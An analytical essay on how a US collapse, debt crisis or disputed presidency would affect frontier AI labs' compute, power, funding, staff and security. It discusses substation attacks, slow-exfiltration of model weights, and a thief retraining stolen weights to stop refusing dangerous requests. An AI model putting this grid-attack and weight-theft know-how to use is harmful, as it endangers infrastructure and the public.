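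The V-Dem Institute in Sweden measures democracy with the help of several thousand scholars. For the first time in more than 50 years, its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) does not classify the United States as a liberal democracy, and it puts the country back at its 1965 level. The main reason is that Congress restrains the president less. V-Dem's measure of that restraint fell by a third in 2025 and is at its lowest in over a century, while its measures for elections stayed stable. Judges, lawyers and law professors rate the rule of law at its lowest in at least a decade, according to UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026).

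A more recent survey is slightly more hopeful. In July 2026, 568 political scientists gave American democracy an average of 60 points out of 100, as Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports. That is below the 67 of November 2024 but above the low of 53 in April 2025, and about level with Mexico. They also estimated what the country would be like in 2032:

| The United States in 2032 | Mean probability |
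|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on power | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 41% |
| Unfair elections, weak checks | 27% |
| Leaders whom voters can't remove, no real checks | 8% |

A country can have a very low democracy score without its government collapsing. China is near the bottom of V-Dem's index, but its government is strong enough to decide which AI researchers may travel abroad. A falling score is mainly a warning of coercion and expropriation, and is weak evidence of whether the state can still provide basic services.

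The November 2026 elections tested whether a constitutional crisis was close. Bright Line Watch (2026) noted before the vote that the prospect of Republican losses had raised fears of federal interference. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026). President Trump had said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results but questioned their honesty a few days later, as The News International's *'Not Honest'* (2026) reports. This had very little effect. By November 5, America 2.0's *120th Congress* (2026), an online tracker, had found no county that refused to certify its results, and a judge had dismissed a Justice Department lawsuit over Alaska's Senate race. In Minnesota, a Republican congressman who lost by about 320 votes out of more than 320,000 requested a recount and lost again,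 according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الديمقراطيون يتوّجون مكاسبهم بالمقعد الـ260 في مجلس النواب*.

### How likely a collapse is

Forecasts of an American civil war differ partly because people mean different things by the term. In 2017 the journalist Thomas Ricks asked national security experts how likely one was within 10 to 15 years. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a consensus of about 35 percent. One of them, the diplomat Keith Mines, defined civil war as large-scale violence that rejected political authority and needed the National Guard to stop it, a definition that a bad riot might meet. In a 2022 YouGov poll, 43 percent of Americans thought a civil war at least somewhat likely within ten years, but respondents could interpret the term for themselves.

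Academic researchers often use the thresholds of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts fighting between a government and an organized group as an armed conflict if it kills at least 25 people in a year, and as a war if it kills at least 1,000. A country can meet such a threshold and still be far from collapse. Uppsala lists the United States as having had an armed conflict with al-Qaeda in 2001, and the American government kept working.

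Democracy has rarely broken down in rich countries. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. The United States is now about five times as rich as Argentina was then. Thailand has since lost its democracy to coups at a somewhat higher income than Argentina's, and elected governments in Turkey and Hungary have eroded democracy there, but all three states kept functioning. A democracy's age seems to protect it less than wealth does, since Chile and Uruguay had long democratic traditions before their coups in 1973.

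A rough calculation gives an upper limit. Suppose there have been about 30 rich democracies over the past 50 years, which makes 1,500 country-years, and none of them collapsed. When an event has never happened in $n$ independent trials, statisticians often take $3/n$ as the highest plausible probability per trial. Here that is

$$3 / 1{,}500 = 0.2\%$$

a year, or about 1 percent over five years. The trials aren't really independent, and the United States has an unusually well-armed population and a president who has concentrated power at a speed V-Dem calls unprecedented. Its risk could be several times higher than this and a collapse would still be much less likely than more coercion of the labs, which has already happened.

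A default by the federal government is more likely than a collapse and would be less serious. Investors can insure against one with credit default swaps, which pay out if the government misses a payment and doesn't make it within three days. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago used the prices of these swaps to estimate the chance of a default at about 4 percent in April 2023, during a fight in Congress over the debt limit, and 6 percent at the peak of a similar fight in 2011. Congress raised or suspended the limit both times.

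### Two presidents

Suppose both candidates claim to have won the 2028 presidential election, and both take the oath in January 2029. The Supreme Court rules for one of them, but some states and federal agencies ignore the decision.

The power would probably stay on, because private companies, cities and regional operators run most of the American grid and would have no reason to stop. One exception is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that supplies the city utility in Memphis, where SpaceXAI has large data centers. But the authority's engineers would also want to avoid a blackout.

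Chips would also keep arriving, mostly as finished servers from Taiwan and Mexico, as long as customs officers kept working. American data centers abroad would have more trouble. One of two rival Commerce Departments might grant an operator in Malaysia an export license while the other prohibited the export. Taiwan would probably follow whichever side seemed able to defend it.

Frontier AI development would be most vulnerable to a loss of funding, because investors would postpone decisions until they knew whose courts would enforce a contract. Business can continue under rival governments, however. Libya has had them for most of the time since 2014, yet a single national oil company went on selling oil and paying the proceeds to the central bank in Tripoli, because both sides needed the money. But in January 2020, one side's forces shut down the oil ports and fields to put pressure on the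 other. Production fell from about 1.2 million barrels a day to less than 100,000 and did not recover until the autumn. An American faction could likewise shut down data centers to put pressure on its rivals.

Foreign researchers already in the country could keep working, but one visiting family in India might be unable to get a new visa from a consulate. Hiring more foreign researchers would be even harder, because most work visas need a certificate from the Labor Department, which has stopped issuing them during past government shutdowns.

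Both presidents would want the best models for intelligence work and cyberattacks, and each would want to keep them from the other. A lab might therefore receive contradictory orders from them on the same day, each with a threat of prosecution. The lab would have more to fear from whichever side had troops near its offices.

The closest American precedent is the election of 1876, when several states sent rival sets of results to Washington. Congress settled the dispute two days before the inauguration. If frontier work slowed by a third during a similar four-month dispute, the United States would lose less than six weeks of its seven-month lead.

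### When lenders lose confidence

US government debt reached a record $40.79 trillion on November 24, 2026, close to the legal limit of $41.1 trillion, according to *US-Schuldenobergrenze* (2026). Several institutes expect the government to reach the limit in February or March 2027. The Treasury could then move money between accounts for a while, but it would run out of cash between August and December. In Hindustan Times' *Tax expert warns US midterms could set up 2027 debt limit standoff*, Andrew Lautz of the Tax Foundation says Democrats could use the deadline to seek policy changes, possibly including reversing some cuts to health care and food aid. He thinks a default would have "catastrophic financial and economic consequences."

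If Congress let the Treasury miss a payment, it could end the default the same day by raising the debt limit. A debt crisis is harder to end because it starts when lenders doubt that the government will ever get its finances under control. There are some warning signs. *U.S. debt is increasingly at the mercy of the market* (Ma, 2026) reports that a ratings agency has called the country's medium-term fiscal path unsustainable. *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge* (Ma, 2026) describes a scenario in which interest rates rise by a percentage point and the debt held by the public reaches 222 percent of GDP by 2056.

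Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street’s true fears about U.S. debt* puts net interest payments at $1.05 trillion in fiscal 2026, about a fifth of federal revenue. Raising the interest rate on the whole debt by one percentage point would eventually add about $400 billion a year. The article also reports that the interest rate on ten-year government bonds went above 5 percent this year. Some investors blame the big technology companies, which have borrowed so much to build data centers that they compete with the government for lenders. Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, blames the government's own finances. He thinks that if AI borrowing were the cause, the rate that markets expect for the more distant future should have fallen when AI stocks fell sharply after the November elections, but it did not.

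This is only one week of market prices. Investors also bought government bonds during the sell-off because they still consider them safe, whereas in a real debt crisis they would sell them. Rich countries have tended to back down quickly when investors sell their bonds. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Bond prices crashed, the Bank of England intervened within days, and the prime minister had left office by the end of October.

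The United States borrows in its own currency, so it can always create dollars to pay its lenders. If it did so on a large scale, the crisis would be one of inflation and a falling dollar. If the dollar lost half its value against Taiwan's currency, a chipmaker with costs in Taiwan dollars would seek twice as many US dollars for the same wafer and might ask for payment in advance.

The labs would probably suffer more from this than from having two presidents, because they depend on outside money. Roughly a third of Anthropic's revenue, about $27 billion a year at October's rate, comes from abroad. That would cover only about a quarter of the likely cost of its five largest compute contracts once the suppliers deliver everything. Inflation would make the lab's old dollar debts easier to repay, but suppliers would try to renegotiate. If the government could still borrow, it might rescue a lab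 in exchange for control, as it did with AIG.

The electricity supply might hold for a year or two and then deteriorate. After Argentina defaulted in December 2001, the government converted utility bills from dollars to pesos and froze them while the peso lost most of its value. Utilities stopped investing, and by 2004 the country was short of energy. An American government under pressure from voters could also freeze bills.

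Employees' dollar salaries would lose value, and they would get offers in euros, pounds or yuan. For those considering a move to London, house prices would matter more than visas. The model weights would be fairly safe as long as the guards and security engineers still got paid, but a bribe from a foreign intelligence service could be worth much more to them than it would be today.

### Fighting and power cuts

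Many modern civil wars begin with small armed groups and no front line. In the United States, such groups might attack officials, courthouses and power lines. Governors would call out the National Guard, some units would refuse orders, and the police would withdraw from parts of the country.

Data centers would be among the targets. The Soufan Center (2025), which studies extremism, found threats to sabotage them in online comments about new construction. Such threats take little effort to make, and hardly anyone has acted on them, but the grid that powers data centers is easy to attack. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose that supplies Silicon Valley, and nobody has identified them. The utility rerouted the power and avoided a large blackout. In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 homes and businesses without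 electricity, some of them for days. A federal study that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2014 found that losing nine critical substations on a hot day could black out most of the country. The study relied on a simulation, and utilities have improved their defenses since, but buyers now often wait two years or more for a new large transformer.

Backup generators would not help for long. A gallon of diesel yields about 14 kilowatt-hours, so a one-gigawatt data center would burn

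$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h}}{14\ \text{kWh per gallon}} \approx 1.7\ \text{million gallons}$$

a day, or roughly 200 tanker trucks. Some AI data centers have their own gas turbines, but gas pipelines may depend on the grid as well. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, blackouts cut power to gas compressors, which reduced the gas supply and made the blackouts worse.

A power cut alone does little damage to a model in training, because the lab saves copies of the model as it trains and can restart from the last one. Labs would also move the work to quieter parts of the country, since they spread their compute over many sites and fighting would be unlikely to break out everywhere at once.

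New chips would be much harder to get. Airlines avoid war zones, ordinary property insurance excludes war, and a supplier with a long queue of customers would send its servers to someone else. Many of the staff would leave San Francisco if they felt unsafe there. Foreign researchers would probably go first because they have another country to return to, and Americans could move to the labs' London offices if Britain gave them visas. A lab could end up with most of its staff in Europe and its chips in Ohio, with no guarantee that the chips would keep running from one day to the next.

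### Stealing models in the disorder

The labs' weights are not well protected even in peacetime. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report warning that attackers could steal models from the top AI data centers or cheaply disable the sites for months. In 2024, the research organization RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery, hacking and breaking in.

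Disorder would make some of these much easier than others. A looter who steals a switched-off server usually gets encrypted disks, which are useless without the keys. The greater danger is an employee with access who is no longer being paid, or a militia that forces such a person to help.

A lab can limit how fast data leaves its network. At 10 megabits per second, copying out 3 terabytes of model weights would take 28 days, compared with 40 minutes on a fast line. That is enough time to catch a thief if somebody investigates the alarm, but in a collapse the security team may no longer be coming to work.

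A thief would need at least 38 H100 chips just to hold a model of that size in memory. A criminal gang could rent that many abroad, and any government could buy them. The thief could also train the model further to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The lab could not ban users of the stolen copy or watch for misuse.

Stolen weights normally lose their value within months because better models come out. If AI development in the United States stopped, stolen weights would stay near the frontier for much longer, so a collapse would make theft more rewarding as well as easier.

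Some copies might leave with the owners' consent. A lab's executives could send the weights to a friendly government in return for visas and chips, or publish them so that no single faction had sole control. They could also delete the weights to prevent theft, but that would destroy the company's most valuable property, so they would probably hesitate until it was too late.

### A tenth, half or all of American compute

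The formula for attacks on data centers also applies to a whole country. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, so losing a tenth of US compute would reduce the world total by about 7.2 percent. The shorter times in the table assume that chip factories keep to their old schedule and sell everything they make, while the longer ones assume that the remaining compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

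| American compute lost | Share of world compute | Time until the world's total recovers | Time until the American total recovers | What remains, compared with China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 7.2% | About 4 weeks | 5–6 weeks | 6.5 times as much |
| Half | 36% | 4–6 months | 5–9 months | 3.6 times as much |
| All | 72% | 7–17 months | At least 9 months | None |

Chinese developers are about seven months behind, so it would hardly matter if the United States lost a tenth of its compute. Losing half would set American labs back by roughly the length of their lead. But they would still have several times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, and would probably stay ahead by a smaller margin. The United States would have to lose 86 percent of its compute to fall to China's level, or 80 percent by Segal's figures for May 2025, which give the United States 75 percent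 of compute and China 15 percent.

If all American compute disappeared, China would have a little over a third of what was left. The rest would be divided among many owners in Europe, Japan, the Gulf and elsewhere.

Progress also depends on better methods, which a count of chips ignores. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates the effect on a single lab. Its model measures a lab's best AI by its effective training compute $E$, which grows according to

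$$\frac{dE}{dt} = T \cdot S,$$

where $T$ is the computing power the lab uses for training and $S$ is how much its methods get out of each unit. If the lab loses nine-tenths of its compute, progress at first becomes ten times slower. It then recovers partway, because the lab keeps finding better methods, though more slowly than before. These assumptions imply that a lab with $1/k$ of its former compute ends up slower by a factor of

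$$N = k^{(\alpha+\beta)/(1+\beta)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly research depends on compute for experiments, and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The essay's central estimate for a tenfold cut is $N = 6$, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. That implies an exponent of about 0.78, so a lab that lost half its compute would be

$$2^{0.78} \approx 1.7$$

times slower. A year of progress would take about 20 months. The estimate depends heavily on how fast methods are improving today, which is quite uncertain, and partly on a poll of AI researchers.

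### What the arithmetic leaves out

The largest omission is American money, which pays for most of the chips and buildings that add to the world's compute. Suppose the world's stock of chips would normally grow from 100 to 250 in a year, but the United States, which now gets 78 percent of new compute, drops out. If other countries bought only as many chips as they do now, they would add 33 to the 28 they already had, for a total of 61 instead of 250. TSMC would surely cut its prices to find more buyers, but it is hard to see who could replace the Americans quickly.

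Chip design is also American. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google's chip designers are in California. TSMC could keep making current chips because it already has the patterns. A new generation would need the designers and their software, most of which comes from two Californian companies, Synopsys and Cadence. Even ASML, in the Netherlands, relies on a factory in San Diego for its light sources. A long American breakdown would slow Taiwan's chip factories even if nobody attacked them.

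American customers would disappear too, since a hospital or bank that can't pay its staff won't pay for Claude. Foreign buyers would remain, but many would be in a recession, because so much of the world's trade and finance depends on the dollar.

The formula probably overstates the loss, because it treats lost chips as destroyed, while in a breakdown most of them would be idle. If the power came back after 18 months, a lab could switch on the chips it still had. By then, though, the rest of the world might have four times as many chips as before if its growth had continued.

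*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models in more detail what happens when military strikes destroy 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute. The strikes hardly delay superintelligence unless the attacker also hits the chip factories, because so many new chips arrive each year. The government can make up for most of the damage from a much larger attack by giving nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading lab. But the model assumes that the country is determined to continue, pays whatever it takes and keeps to its construction schedule. A collapsed government could do none of this. A collapse would be closer to the model's harshest case, in which the attacker also destroys the chip supply and 90 percent of whatever compute the country adds later. A comment under *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* puts the delay from a similar lasting loss at about seven and a half years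 if the loss comes early, and at six months if superintelligence is almost ready.

### Would the work stop, slow down or move?

Frontier AI development would probably continue in China, where labs have their own staff, chips and government support. Those labs would still be harmed, because they use many American-designed chips and China's economy depends on exports. If the formula above applied to whole countries, a frontier led by China with a seventh of America's present compute would advance at between a fifth and a quarter of its current speed. This estimate is crude because the formula models a single company. Chinese labs have also done better so far than their compute would suggest, partly because they could learn from labs ahead of them.

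Europe would have researchers and customers but too little available electricity. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how quickly a country can supply power matters more to data center investors than energy prices or tax breaks. In many democracies, permits, grid connections, transmission lines and equipment all take too long, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends faster reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy. These reforms would have to come before a crisis, because a European government that started after an American collapse would fall further behind China while it built. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a large chip order takes about half a year and a new data center one to two years.

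Google DeepMind is the lab most likely to continue outside the United States, since many of its researchers are in London and Google owns data centers in several European countries. It would still need new chips designed in California and money from Google's advertising business.

If the United States could no longer pay the forces that help defend the Gulf, Abu Dhabi would need another protector more urgently than a frontier AI lab.

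If two people claimed the presidency, or the government defaulted on its debt for a few weeks, most frontier AI development would stay in the United States and slow somewhat. After a long currency crisis, more of the staff and new data centers would go abroad, and the American lead could disappear within about two years. Only a general collapse would be likely to give China the lead, and frontier development would then advance slowly for years.

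### Companies as their own protectors

A company worth a trillion dollars might try to operate without the state. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who thinks technology companies already exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, and points out that they could cut weaker states off from their services in a dispute. A lab could hire guards, buy gas turbines and pay its staff from accounts in Switzerland. SpaceXAI belongs to a company with its own satellite internet network, so it could stay online if local cables failed.

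For decades, Shell and other oil companies in the Niger Delta have paid for police and run their own power plants while gangs have stolen oil from their pipelines. They stayed because the oil was there, and they could afford to because buyers abroad paid in dollars. An AI lab could also sell to foreign customers over the internet, but its chips are worth more somewhere safe, so it would have less reason to stay and defend them.

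Private security also has to protect the power lines, gas pipelines, water supply and roads that a data center depends on, which run for hundreds of miles through land the company doesn't control. Any armed group along the way can demand payment. The company's own guards might also turn on it, since they would be armed and it would have only a contract to restrain them.

Under these conditions, a lab might be able to keep an existing model running for paying customers with a small staff at one well-guarded site. Building the next model would require shipments of new chips, hundreds of researchers who felt safe enough to come to work, and investors willing to pay for both.

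### Safer through delay or more dangerous

Some people who fear superintelligence might welcome almost any delay, since researchers do not yet know how to make it reliably safe. A collapse could delay it by a year or several. No sensible person would choose a collapse for this purpose, because it would be a catastrophe for more than 300 million Americans, but whether the extra time would be useful is still worth asking.

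*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* argues that delays won by force are of "low quality" because a country under attack would hide its labs in fortified sites, put them under military control and hurry to build something that could defeat its attacker. A collapse has no attacker, so this would happen less in the United States itself. Foreign governments that saw a chance to overtake the Americans could still spend more on AI and take less care over safety, especially if they suspected that a rival had stolen the best American models.

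The time would also be hard to use. Many researchers who study frontier model safety work for the same labs, in the same cities, and would lose their chips and salaries too. Researchers abroad could continue with open-weight models, and the safety institutes in London and elsewhere would survive, but nobody could enforce American rules on testing or investigate what a lab or a thief was doing with a model.

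Some of the lost time would come back later. If methods went on improving at their recent rate, halving the compute needed every eight months, then after three years the same chips would be worth

$$2^{36/8} \approx 23$$

times as much. They would improve more slowly with fewer experiments, but labs that switched their data centers back on could still advance very quickly at first, with new staff and perhaps no regulator.

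Whether the delay caused by a collapse would outweigh the risk of stolen model weights depends mostly on how dangerous the present course is. Someone who thinks American labs will probably lose control of a superintelligent system within two years might prefer even a chaotic delay to none. Someone who worries more about terrorists or hostile governments using today's models would fear the thefts most. The thefts seem more certain than any benefit from the delay, because existing weights can leak in the first weeks of disorder, while the benefit depends on foreign labs not filling the gap and on safety researchers finding somewhere to work. An agreement between governments to slow development for the same length of time as the collapse would keep the researchers employed and the weights under guard.
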